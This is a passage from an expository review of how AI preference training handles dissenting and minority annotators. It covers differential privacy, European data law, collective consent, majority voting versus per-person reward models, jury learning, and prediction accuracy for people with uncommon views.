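Any user's data can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε, apart from the small allowance δ. If both ε and δ are 0, her data have no effect. The maximum factor is about 20 at ε = 3 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, so a higher ε means weaker privacy. These are worst-case limits, and in practice an attacker can often learn much less.

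Zhang and colleagues apply the guarantee only to users' preferences and treat the prompts and responses as public. This makes sense when the developer wrote the prompts. But in PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment, annotators wrote prompts of their own, which can reveal as much about them as their preferences do.

Protecting all of a user's judgements reduces accuracy far more than protecting one. With a privacy budget of ε = 3, randomised response can record a single preference correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the user supplies 50 preferences and the budget is split equally among them, the proportion recorded correctly falls to 51.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

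Developers can get better results by adding noise during training. At each step, the computer calculates how each user's judgements would change the model, caps the size of that change, averages the changes over many users and adds random noise to the average. The noise obscures rare patterns more than common ones because it is the same size however many people share a pattern. Suppose it is ten times as large as the biggest change one user can cause. If a thousand users all push the model in the same direction, their combined effect will be 100 times as large as the noise, but the effect of five users will be only half as large as the noise. Some of the noise cancels out over many steps, though the thousand users keep their advantage.

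Differential privacy ensures that one person's data can hardly change the model. This unavoidably conflicts with representing a person who is alone in her view, because representation requires that her view can affect what the model does. The limit loosens quickly for groups. At ε = 1, one person's data can change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to 2.7, and ten people's data together can change it by a factor of up to 22,000. So differential privacy does not rule out influence for small groups, and how much influence they lose depends on the method.

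The method that Zhang and colleagues propose could disadvantage minorities. To keep the noise low, it discards users at each step whose effect on the model is unlike most other people's. It always keeps a user if at least two thirds of the sampled users resemble her closely enough, and always discards her if fewer than half do. Quality filters remove dissenting annotators in much the same way, though their purpose is to exclude spam rather than protect privacy. The method may do less harm than it appears to, because it compares users by their average over all their judgements, so somebody who dissents on only a few questions will still look ordinary. Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect on minorities.

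They did measure the overall effect on performance. In one experiment, a small Gemma 2 model learned to summarise texts from 1,800 users with 50 preferences each. At ε = 8, GPT-4 rated its summaries better than those of the same model before preference training 63 per cent of the time. At ε = 3 the figure was only 39 per cent, so under the stricter guarantee the training had made the model worse. Taking five preferences from each user instead of 50, with the total held constant, reduced the noise at ε = 3 by about 70 per cent. A developer who recruits more people and asks less of each can therefore offer the same privacy with less noise, and will probably hear a wider range of views.

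Two older studies tested whether differential privacy reduces model quality more for some people than for others. In *Privacy Regularization* (2021), Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues trained small language models on the emails of 100 people at a company and compared the five people with the most emails to the five with the fewest. Under user-level differential privacy, the loss in quality differed between the two groups by 29 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The difference was 7 points with the researchers' own method, which trains the model so that a second network can't identify who wrote a text. This method held up well against the attacks they tried but has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In their main privacy tests, the differentially private models had practically no guarantee either, because noise strong enough to provide one (at an ε of about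 7) ruined the model.

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, found that differential privacy can widen or narrow the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. In one task, models had to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up less than 1 per cent of the training images. With ordinary training, a strict privacy guarantee (ε of about 1) widened the gap from 0.556 to 0.770. The same guarantee narrowed it from 0.514 to 0.056 when they used a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model is serving worst. Their explanation is that such methods work only if the model is kept from memorising individual examples, and the noise added for privacy does this.

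This shows that privacy need not hurt minorities, but although the gap shrank on four of the five datasets, only the photographs showed a large change. On American product reviews, the model's overall score fell from 0.90 to 0.34, and a model that performs badly for everyone will naturally treat groups more equally. The method also needs a group label on every training example, so developers would have to record who belongs to the minority in order to protect it from the side effects of privacy. Neither study used preference data, and both used models that are tiny by present standards, so it is still unknown how much dissenting annotators would lose.

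### Sensitive data in European law

In the European Union, developers who record such labels have to comply with Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used for identification, and data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition extends to data that reveal this information only indirectly.

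This may affect preference data even when a developer doesn't ask about annotators' backgrounds. If the developer knows who gave which answers, an annotator's choices between responses about immigration may well count as data about her political opinions. California's privacy law, the basis for much of King and colleagues' analysis, defines sensitive information to include health, ethnicity, religion and union membership, but not political opinions.

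The most relevant exceptions to the prohibition are explicit consent to a specified purpose, data that the person has plainly made public herself, and scientific research with legal safeguards. King and colleagues found that the companies which mentioned the GDPR relied on "legitimate interest", which can justify the use of ordinary personal data but is not one of the exceptions in Article 9. Consent therefore matters more for sensitive data, and under the GDPR people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. But the law does not oblige a developer to keep information that identifies people just so that they can exercise their rights, and it does not apply to truly anonymous data. The imaginary tweet dataset might therefore be lawful even though nobody can withdraw from it.

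The EU's AI Act adds a narrow permission. As originally passed, it let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough, and to delete the sensitive data afterwards. The 2026 amendment grew out of a European Commission proposal to extend the permission to other AI systems and models, which would make it easier to check whether a chatbot serves disabled people worse than others. But predicting what each annotator will prefer is a different purpose from finding bias, so a developer who wants to record people's religion to make such predictions will probably still need their explicit consent.

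### Collective consent and the right to refuse

Individual consent doesn't fully protect people, because a model can learn about a person from other people. King and colleagues note that models can infer things even about people who have never used one. In the earlier example, 60 of the group's 100 members kept their chats out of the data, but the developer could still estimate their views from the 40 who stayed. Refusing protects a member's own words but does almost nothing to change how the model describes the group, and that description affects every member. Some therefore argue that the group should also have a say in the decision.

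Indigenous peoples have done the most to develop the idea of data sovereignty, the right of a people to govern data about its members, lands and culture. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, include collective benefit and the authority to control data. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected about 300 hours of recorded Māori speech from volunteers and used it to build its own speech recognition. It has kept control of the recordings instead of handing them to large technology companies, and licenses its data for uses that benefit Māori.

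Even a community that wants to take part benefits from being able to refuse. Díaz and colleagues warn of "predatory inclusion", in which a project brings marginalised people into a dataset on terms that exploit them. A community that can't say no has little chance of getting better terms. Ziems and colleagues think more diverse data may not be enough unless communities can continue to oversee how developers use the data.

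Collective consent requires someone to decide for the group. A Māori tribe has institutions that can speak for it, but wheelchair users as a whole and the speakers of most dialects do not. A collective refusal also excludes members who wanted to contribute, and they may be the ones who disagree with the leadership. Requiring each individual's consent as well as the group's would protect members who want to stay out, but it wouldn't help those who want to be heard. A rule could let them contribute as individuals and forbid the developer to present their views as the group's, but a model trained on their words may still associate their views with the group.

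A more practical objection is that when people refuse to be in the data, a model has to represent them using other text. The written record of African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, shows what that text might be like. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched twelve public collections of training text and found that the variety made up as little as 0.007 per cent of the documents. Even this figure is probably too high, since native speakers often found none of the variety's features in documents that the software had picked out. Some of the other documents were rap lyrics, companies' social media posts or text that did not seem to come from native speakers. In one widely used collection, more than a quarter of the texts in African American Language may have been unsuitable for a model to imitate because they reinforced harmful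 stereotypes.

These speakers were missing from the data even though none had refused to be included. A model trained on these collections can still produce something that resembles African American Language, and if more speakers withheld their writing, the lyrics and imitations would make up a larger share of what it learned from. But contributing more might not help much. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters that developers use to select good training text, and most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language. A developer's filter could therefore discard writing that a community had agreed to share.

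The weight of the objection depends on whether the developer needs the community's participation. Nobody can build good speech recognition for Māori without recordings of Māori speakers, so refusing to provide them blocks the product and gives the community bargaining power. But an assistant will usually answer questions about a community's opinions, such as what wheelchair users think of car-free streets, even if nobody in that community agreed to contribute data. Refusal would be safer if developers made their assistants flag answers based on little evidence, but a community that stays out has no obvious way to make developers do this.

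## From majority votes to models of individual people

Before training a model on people's judgements, developers usually pool them into one label or score for each text. Pooling takes little effort and does little harm when disagreement is mostly accidental, but it favours the larger group when people differ systematically. Newer methods keep each person's judgements separate and train a model to predict how that person would judge a text they haven't seen.

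### What pooling does

Suppose an assistant can answer a question about getting to the station in two ways. Response A is short, and response B is longer because it explains where the lifts are. Eighty per cent of residents prefer A with probability 0.9, so they pick it nine times in ten. The other 20 per cent prefer A with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

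Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05. The larger group's gap would be about 2.20 and the smaller group's −2.20. A gap of 1.05 represents a mild preference for A, which nobody in the city has.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that a pooled reward model which fits its data perfectly always reproduces the share of votes in this way. They also prove that the smaller of two disagreeing groups ends up further from the pooled probability. In this example, the larger group is 16 percentage points away and the smaller group 64, which would rise to 76 if the smaller group shrank to 5 per cent of residents. They call pooling equivalent to majority voting, which is slightly too strong, because the size of the gap still shows that people were divided.

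Most of that information can disappear when the developer tunes the language model. If the model was equally likely to write A or B before tuning, the odds of A to B afterwards are e^(1.05/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. At β = 1, the tuned model writes A 74 per cent of the time, which matches the vote. At β = 0.1, it writes B about once in 35,000 answers. A model that always writes A suits the larger group 90 per cent of the time and the smaller group 10 per cent of the time.

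A majority vote loses the information earlier. If five random residents compare A with B and the developer keeps only the winner, A will win about 89 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to these results would score A about 2.05 higher than B, close to the larger group's own gap. It would describe that group well but barely reflect the other.

Prabhakaran and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each annotator's labels agreed with the majority's on eight tasks: detecting hate speech, telling positive texts from negative ones, and recognising six emotions. For joy, the majority label represented most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, and agreement was similarly low for about a third of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive or negative.

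In that last group, the gap mentioned earlier between white and Black annotators was statistically significant but small, with average kappas of 0.42 and 0.37. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women, or between liberals, moderates and conservatives. The gap between the two racial averages was also much smaller than the spread within each racial group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. Race therefore explains only a little of who loses out in a majority vote, and some of the low scores probably come from annotators who weren't paying attention.

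### One reward model or several

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that no single reward model can serve a population with diverse preferences. They start from the same weighted average as above. If group u makes up a share η(u) of the population and prefers A with probability p(u), the pooled probability is the sum of η(u)·p(u) over all the groups. They then prove that a model tuned on the pooled score must fall short of the best model for group u by at least

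c · ε · (1 − η(u))

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and c depends on the model and the strength of the penalty. In the example above, this minimum is four times as high for the smaller group as for the larger one.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It is fairly obvious that one score can't be ideal for two groups who want opposite things, and the theorem doesn't show how large the loss is in practice, but their experiments give some idea. They had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators with opposite tastes in how expert a response should sound, and fitted one reward model to all the comparisons. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted their choices correctly 67 and 70 per cent of the time. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72 per cent for the large group and 42 per cent for the small one,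 which is worse than chance.

Their remedy first sorts annotators into groups without using information about who they are. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. A program assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes her recorded choices most probable, then refits each reward model to the choices of its annotators. It repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In the experiment, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

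The developer then tunes one language model for everybody. At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score. Chakraborty and colleagues take this approach from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the egalitarian model beat the untuned one 57.5 per cent of the time by the first group's taste and 60 per cent by the second's. A model tuned on a pooled score, using data split ten to one between the groups, won 55 and 45 per cent of the time. However, the egalitarian model seems to have been trained on equal amounts of data from each group, and a pooled model trained on equal amounts won 56 and 52 per cent of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from balancing the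 data.

The egalitarian rule works best when some response suits everyone. In another of their experiments, 80 per cent of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and hardly cared about length, while the rest wanted short reviews and were indifferent to tone. A short, positive review satisfies both. If the only options are A and B from the example above, the best result under the rule is to answer A half the time and B the other half. Each group then gets the response it prefers 50 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent for the smaller group but down from 90 per cent for the larger.

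Identifying the worst-off group is also a problem. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to all of one group's scores could stop it from counting as worst off without changing its predicted choices. The developer first has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which involves deciding how one group's dissatisfaction compares with another's.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The egalitarian method served the minority badly unless the minority supplied about 20 per cent of the data. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so a small group gets an inaccurate model, and the algorithm then optimises for the wrong score. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a set of traits from everybody's comparisons, and uses each group's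 own data only to estimate how much weight that group gives each trait. This improved the win rate by up to 20 per cent and helped most when the minority was small. The method still needs a person or a clustering program to assign people to groups.

### Disagreement as information

All these methods treat annotators' disagreement as something to learn from, a view called perspectivism that departs from a long tradition. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces one large family of methods to a 1979 technique that assumes every item has a single true label and every annotator has her own error rates. A program guesses the true labels, uses those guesses to estimate how often each annotator errs, then uses the estimates to improve the guesses.

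This is sensible if the question is whether a word is a noun. On a contested question, the program treats a consistent dissenter as someone who makes many mistakes. If her labels tend to be the opposite of everyone else's, it will even count her label of "harmful" as evidence that a post is harmless.

Majority labels can also contradict each other. Different people usually rate different texts, so two hateful sentences with similar content may get opposite labels depending on who rated them. *Dealing with Disagreements*, a 2021 paper on modelling annotators separately, points out that this can happen even when each annotator is consistent. A model trained on the majority labels then has to learn a distinction that no annotator made.

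But some disagreements don't reflect different points of view. Fleisig and colleagues' 2024 paper on perspectivism describes Venezuelan workers whose image labels looked like errors because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. People also contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators did so about 25 per cent of the time.

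This makes it hard to tell a minority view from carelessness. Someone who holds an unusual view should at least hold it consistently, so a developer could show an annotator 20 posts twice and count how often her answers match. Suppose conscientious people repeat themselves 75 per cent of the time, and people who click at random do so 50 per cent of the time. If the developer requires 13 matches, about 10 per cent of the conscientious annotators will fail, and 13 per cent of the random clickers will pass, as will anyone who always clicks "harmless".

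Fleisig and colleagues mention other checks that don't penalise dissent, such as how long people take, whether their answers to related questions are consistent, and how they label a few items on which no reasonable person could disagree. These checks work better in combination. But the developer still has to decide which items no reasonable person could dispute, which is harder for more contested subjects.

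### Predicting each annotator

The most direct way to preserve a person's view is to give her an output of her own. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), a language model turns a text into a list of numbers that summarises it, and each annotator has a small layer that predicts her label from these numbers. The language model learns from everyone's labels, while each layer learns only from its own annotator's. With 18 annotators, the model predicts 18 labels for a new post. On seven subjective tasks, this approach did as well as or better than the baseline models, and the spread of its predictions tracked the annotators' actual disagreement more closely than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty.

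Separate layers become impractical when thousands of people have labelled 20 texts each. The alternative is to represent each annotator by a vector, a short list of numbers e, and to use one function for everyone:

P(label | text, annotator) = softmax(φ(h, e))

Here φ is a learned function that combines the text with the annotator's vector e, and softmax turns its output into probabilities. The numbers in e have no preset meaning. Training adjusts them to help predict the person's labels, so people who judge alike tend to end up with similar vectors.

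The idea comes from collaborative filtering, which streaming services use to recommend films. If two subscribers have liked the same forty films and one of them likes a forty-first, the other probably will too. Annotation is harder because a new post, unlike a film, has no ratings from other people. The model has to rely on the post's wording and its resemblance to posts the annotator has already labelled.

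Sharing information between people in this way is called partial pooling, and Xu and Jurgens report that the most successful models use it. A simple version shows what it costs. Suppose people flag 20 per cent of posts on average, and the developer gives this average as much weight as ten labels. Someone who has flagged all five of the posts she has seen then gets an estimate of

(5 + 10 × 0.2) / (5 + 10) ≈ 0.47

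If she flags a hundred out of a hundred, her estimate rises to 0.93. Because the estimate moves gradually, five clicks can't change it too much, but a person with unusual views also looks fairly ordinary until she has rated many items. Neural networks do the same thing less explicitly, though this doesn't tell us how well they serve such people.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) models groups of like-minded annotators instead of individuals. For every pair of annotators, a program measures agreement (kappa) on the texts both have labelled and uses one minus kappa as the distance between them. It then groups annotators who tend to agree into clusters. A majority vote within each cluster sets that cluster's label for each text, and a language model learns to predict every cluster's label. The method needs an anonymous number to show which labels came from the same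 person, but no information about anyone's background.

Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages, but clustering made a difference only in the 15 datasets where different people had labelled different texts. One dataset contained social media posts in Nigerian Pidgin, labelled by 11 annotators. The busiest annotator had labelled 7,982 posts and another only 676, too few to train a good model of that person alone. The program sorted the annotators into clusters of three, three and five. The best model of the clusters scored 72 on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives every category equal weight, compared with 50 for the best model of the individuals and 24 for a model trained on majority labels.

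But the study's final answer is a majority vote of the clusters, and the researchers scored it against the majority vote of the original annotators. The scores therefore show that the method got better at predicting what most people said, but not whether it preserved anyone else's view. Clustering changes who has influence, because each cluster gets one vote whatever its size. If ten dissenters among 100 annotators formed one of three clusters, they would have a third of the votes, but they would still lose whenever the other two clusters agreed.

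### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict each annotator's label, a developer can decide openly whose labels count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses a jury as a metaphor for this choice. Its dataset contains 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by 17,280 people, with five ratings per comment. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the annotators disagreed 36 per cent of the time.

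Their model combines a vector for the text, one for the annotator, and one for the groups she belongs to. The group vector helps when an annotator has rated few comments, and her own vector captures how she differs from her groups. To judge a new comment, the developer sets up a jury of twelve by describing who should fill each seat, such as "Black woman" or "conservative". The program draws annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this for many randomly drawn juries of the same composition and reports the median verdict and how often the verdict varied. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's composition that would reverse the decision.

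The jury's composition can decide the outcome. Suppose 80 per cent of wheelchair users and 30 per cent of other people would call a certain joke about ramps harmful. A 12-person jury with four wheelchair users would cast an average of 5.6 votes for "harmful", just under half. With six wheelchair users, the average would rise to 6.6, and the joke would count as harmful more often than not. If wheelchair users are 2 per cent of the population, a proportional jury would give them about a quarter of a seat.

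Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found in the juries implicit in the dataset. This changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels.

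The 14 per cent figure shows that the choice of jury affects the decisions, but we can't tell whether the new decisions were better because there is no agreed standard to check them against. The researchers think the developer should take responsibility for choosing the jury, and the method at least makes that choice visible. However, it also lets the developer try different juries until one gives the answer they want.

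### The people a text is about

A developer who chooses the jurors may not recognise which group a post insults, or may pick people who are likely to agree with him. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) have a model make this choice instead. They assume that when a statement may demean a group, members of that group are usually well placed to judge it, because they bear the harm and know the most about it.

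Their system has two parts. One identifies the group or groups a text targets. The other predicts an annotator's rating of the text from a written description of her. The description covers her background, such as race, age and religion, and her answers to a short survey about what she reads online, whether she has seen or received abuse there, and whether she thinks toxic posts are a problem. To assess a new post, the system identifies the target group and predicts the ratings of annotators in that group.

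Fleisig and colleagues used the same ratings as the jury study and compared their system with a model given only the text. Errors are in points on the rating scale, except in the disagreement row, which shows the error in predicting the variance of the ratings.

| What the model predicted | Error from text alone | Error with background and survey | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22% |
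| How much annotators disagreed | 1.16 | 0.78 | 33% |
| The targeted group's average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 | 22% |

The last row matters most for minorities, because it covers people whom a majority vote would often override. Some improvement was expected, since the text-only model had no information about which five people had rated a post. The system was also 28 per cent better than the text-only model at predicting how much members of a targeted group disagreed with each other, so it wasn't just assigning one opinion to the whole group.

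Adding a number that identified each annotator made the predictions slightly worse, probably because a language model can't do much with an arbitrary number. Jury learning uses such numbers and predicts individuals somewhat better, but the developer has to record who gave which ratings. Fleisig and colleagues also found that three questions, about race, social media use and whether toxic posts are a problem, worked as well as the full list of background questions. A developer could therefore avoid asking about sexual orientation or religion, but then couldn't identify members of those groups.

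The first part of the system is weaker than the second. In a check of 100 posts, it identified exactly the right groups in 58 and was at least partly right in 81. If it identifies the wrong group, the system predicts the wrong people's reactions. The researchers say the system is no substitute for adequate representation in the data, and suggest using it to send posts to human moderators when the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority.

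### Reward models that depend on the user

Chat assistants raise the same problem as content moderation, except that the person whose preference matters is often the one asking. A pooled reward model gives a response y to a prompt x the score r(x, y), whoever is reading. A personalised one gives it the score r(x, h, y), where h is the user's history: her earlier choices, her conversations or what she has told the developer about herself. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

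P(A is preferred to B | x, h) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, h, B) − r(x, h, A)))

In the 80/20 example, the score gap can now be 2.20 for one user and −2.20 for another. For a new user with no history, the best prediction is still the pooled 74 per cent chance of picking A. If she picks B the first time, the probability that she belongs to the smaller group rises from 20 to 69 per cent, and the predicted chance that she picks A next falls to 35 per cent. After a second B, that chance falls to 14 per cent. A short history is enough here because there are only two kinds of people and they tend to answer every question differently.

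Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, learns a vector for each user. The vector is either a shared part plus a personal adjustment or, in another version, a mixture of a limited number of typical vectors. The language model receives this vector with the prompt, along with the user's written self-description if there is one, and the developer tunes the model with a version of direct preference optimisation. Unknown users get the shared part, so until they provide some information they receive roughly what a pooled model would give them.

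In one test, Li and colleagues set seven of ten annotators of text summaries to always prefer the longer summary and the other three to always prefer the shorter. The tuned model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. Li and colleagues count this as success, because an empty summary is the shortest possible and so gets the highest score. The result does show that the model learned the minority's rule separately from the majority's. But a real person who keeps picking the shorter of two summaries presumably still wants a summary, and we can't tell from her choices alone how short a summary she would accept.

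They also tested the method on the PRISM conversations. GPT-4o, playing the users, compared the personalised answers with those of a model that had only the users' descriptions of themselves. The personalised answers won between 62 and 66 per cent of the time. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because the test covered 76 responses to 20 users and counted ties as wins for both sides.

The main obstacle is that most users will provide very few comparisons. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by learning a small number of prototypes, or typical sets of preferences, from everybody's data and treating each user as a weighted mixture of them. Suppose one prototype scores A at 2 and B at −1, and another scores A at −1 and B at 2. A user who is three quarters the first and one quarter the second would score A at 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25 and B at −0.25, which gives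 her an 82 per cent chance of preferring A. For a new user, the program has to estimate only the weights.

In a test on summaries, where artificial groups of users preferred either long or short ones, their best model correctly predicted known users' choices 93 per cent of the time and new users' choices 92 per cent of the time after ten comparisons each. P-RLHF scored only 55 per cent for new users, the same as a pooled model, but it apparently had no comparisons from them. The task was also unusually easy, because the model had only one distinction to learn.

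Prototypes limit which preferences the model can predict. In the version above, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so every user's score gap lies between those of the prototypes. If all the prototypes favour the short answer about the station, the model will predict that every user does too, however often a wheelchair user picks the answer about lifts. The developer can add prototypes, but the program can find one that fits her only if the data contain enough people like her.

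Other designs differ mainly in what they use as h and how they summarise it. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) also writes a user's reward as a weighted sum of a few basic reward functions, and estimates the weights from ten of her responses. Human evaluators preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67 per cent of the time. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), or VPL, infers the user's preferences as a hidden variable and makes the reward depend on it.

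*Group Preference Optimization* (2023), or GPO, trains on many groups, then adapts a model to a new group using a small number of its members' preferences. Its definition of a group includes a single persona. The method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) learns from a user's past conversations and her reactions to each answer, so it needs no comparisons. This requires the least effort from users, but it turns their ordinary conversations into training data, which raises problems of consent.

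| Method | What it needs to know about a person | What happens with someone new |
|---|---|---|
| Separate output for each annotator | Which labels are hers, and a good number of them | The developer has to add and train an output for her |
| Vector for each annotator | Which labels are hers | The model treats her as typical until she has labelled something |
| Clustering by agreement | Her labels on texts that others have labelled too | The program can place her once she shares enough texts with others |
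| Jury learning | Her labels and her background | She can join the pool once she has rated some comments |
| Predicting the targeted group | Her background and survey answers | The model predicts from her answers alone |
| Personalised reward, r(x, h, y) | Her choices, conversations or self-description | She gets roughly the pooled answer at first |

### Whose prediction decides

Even a perfect model of every individual doesn't determine what a system should do. Suppose the developer in the 80/20 example knows each resident's preferences exactly. The table shows how often people would get the response they prefer under five rules.

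| Rule | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority decides, so always A | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| A as often as people vote for it | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| Make the worst-off group as well off as possible | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The people most affected decide, so always B | 10% | 90% | 26% |
| Each user gets her own group's favourite | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The predictions are the same in every row. Xu and Jurgens therefore call pooling a normative choice, and say that most fairness research in this field reports gaps between groups without saying which outcome would be fair. Fleisig and colleagues, in their paper on perspectivism, note that models usually produce a single output even after learning from each person separately, and that researchers have few ways to judge that output except by comparing it with the average label.

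The approach in the last row works only when different people can receive different answers. It is probably the right one for directions to the station. But a forum has to remove a post or leave it up for everyone, and a developer needs a default for users it knows nothing about. In these cases some people's predicted judgements will override others', and a developer who doesn't choose a rule will usually get the one in the first row.

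Users could decide the rule. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news-sharing site whose members try out different juries and agree on one, with four of the twelve seats going to whichever group an article concerns. Members would then have some power over the outcome, but the annotators whose votes the model predicts would have none. Someone who once rated 20 comments for a fee could sit on thousands of these juries without knowing they exist, and would have no way to correct a vote the model got wrong.

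## How well models of individuals fit people with uncommon views

Predicting each person's judgements separately helps someone with unusual views only if the predictions about that person are accurate, and a model's average accuracy can hide whether they are. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time about four fifths of its users and 40 per cent of the time about the rest is 80 per cent accurate overall. Researchers who have compared accuracy across people have mostly found that it falls as a person's views become rarer, though they disagree about how hard this is to fix.

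### Disagreement and prediction error

Lowmanstone and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 15 algorithms and 46 English datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or humour. The algorithms ranged from simple averages to collaborative filtering and neural networks with a separate output for each annotator. None used information about the annotators' backgrounds. Each learned from about 95 per cent of a dataset's ratings and predicted the rest.

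The researchers measured each annotator's dissent with the score described earlier, which is the share of other annotators who rated a text differently, averaged across texts. If an annotator rates a post's offensiveness 4 out of 5 and four others rate it 4, 3, 1 and 1, her score for that post is 0.75. The score treats a 3 and a 1 as equally different from her 4, so on a fine-grained scale it counts near-agreement as full disagreement.

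They then fitted a regression to the algorithms' errors:

error = α + β_D·D + β_S·S + γ·C + ε

The error is the average squared difference between an annotator's predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the scale's range to make different scales comparable. D is her disagreement score and S is the share of texts she did not rate, both measured in standard deviations from her dataset's average. C adjusts for how many of her ratings were in the test, and ε is what the other terms don't explain. α is a separate constant for each pairing of algorithm and dataset, so the regression compares annotators only with others in the same dataset whose ratings the same algorithm predicted.

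The estimate of β_D was 0.025 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), which means that each standard deviation of disagreement adds about 250 to the squared error on a scale from 0 to 100. If an algorithm is typically 20 points off for an average annotator, it will be about 25 points off for someone whose disagreement with the others is one standard deviation above average, and about 30 points off for someone two standard deviations above.

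One of the 15 algorithms predicts that everyone will give a text the average of its known ratings, so it is bound to predict dissenters' ratings badly. But the result hardly changed when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out the simple averages, or any other family of algorithms. The result also held when they refitted the regression 10,000 times on random mixtures of the datasets.

Predictions were no less accurate for annotators who had rated fewer texts. The estimate of β_S was 0.001, and its interval (−0.001 to 0.003) includes zero. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who care about privacy can withhold ratings without losing much accuracy, but they caution that they compared different people and did not test the effect of removing anyone's data. The regression also estimates a single effect of the number of ratings for everybody. Someone who thinks like most people needs few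 ratings, because the algorithm can guess the rest from other people's. The average effect could therefore be close to zero even if people with uncommon views need many more.

Lowmanstone and colleagues also advise dataset creators who want accurate models to work on guidelines that increase agreement. Belay and colleagues likewise found that models generally do better where annotators agree more. Stricter guidelines would probably raise measured accuracy, but partly by getting dissenters to answer like everyone else, which removes the view that was hard to predict.

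### Conviction or carelessness

Minority views and carelessness are hard to tell apart, but they affect prediction differently. On a yes-or-no question, an annotator who clicks at random disagrees with the others about half the time, and no algorithm can predict her answers better than chance. An annotator who says yes exactly when everyone else says no always disagrees with them, but an algorithm that has learned this pattern can predict her answers perfectly. Enough random clickers in a dataset would therefore produce a positive β_D even if the algorithms predicted every sincere dissenter well. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to exclude random clickers.

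*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, the study of hate-speech labels, offers some evidence that disagreement is often sincere. Its annotators highlighted the words that led them to their label. For posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive, the study measured the overlap between two annotators as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58 per cent had an overlap above 0.5, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Their average overlap was 0.59, about the same as the 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label.

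Inattentive readers would be unlikely to pick out the same words, so most of these annotators probably disagreed about where hatred begins. But only three people labelled each post, which is too few to tell a lasting difference in standards from a temporary one. The result also covers only one dataset and one boundary, so we still can't tell how much of the 0.025 comes from carelessness.

### Simulated minorities

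Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found much larger gaps in personalised reward models. They avoided the problem of carelessness by using only simulated users, who never contradict themselves.

Their first dataset, DSP, contains five answers to each prompt: one ordinary answer and four in academic, business, entertainment and literary styles. The researchers created 500 users, each with a fixed favourite kind of answer. Sixty per cent prefer the academic style, 25 per cent prefer the business style, and 5 per cent prefer each of the other three kinds. The users in these three small groups are the minority. Each user supplied 20 comparisons between their favourite and another answer picked at random.

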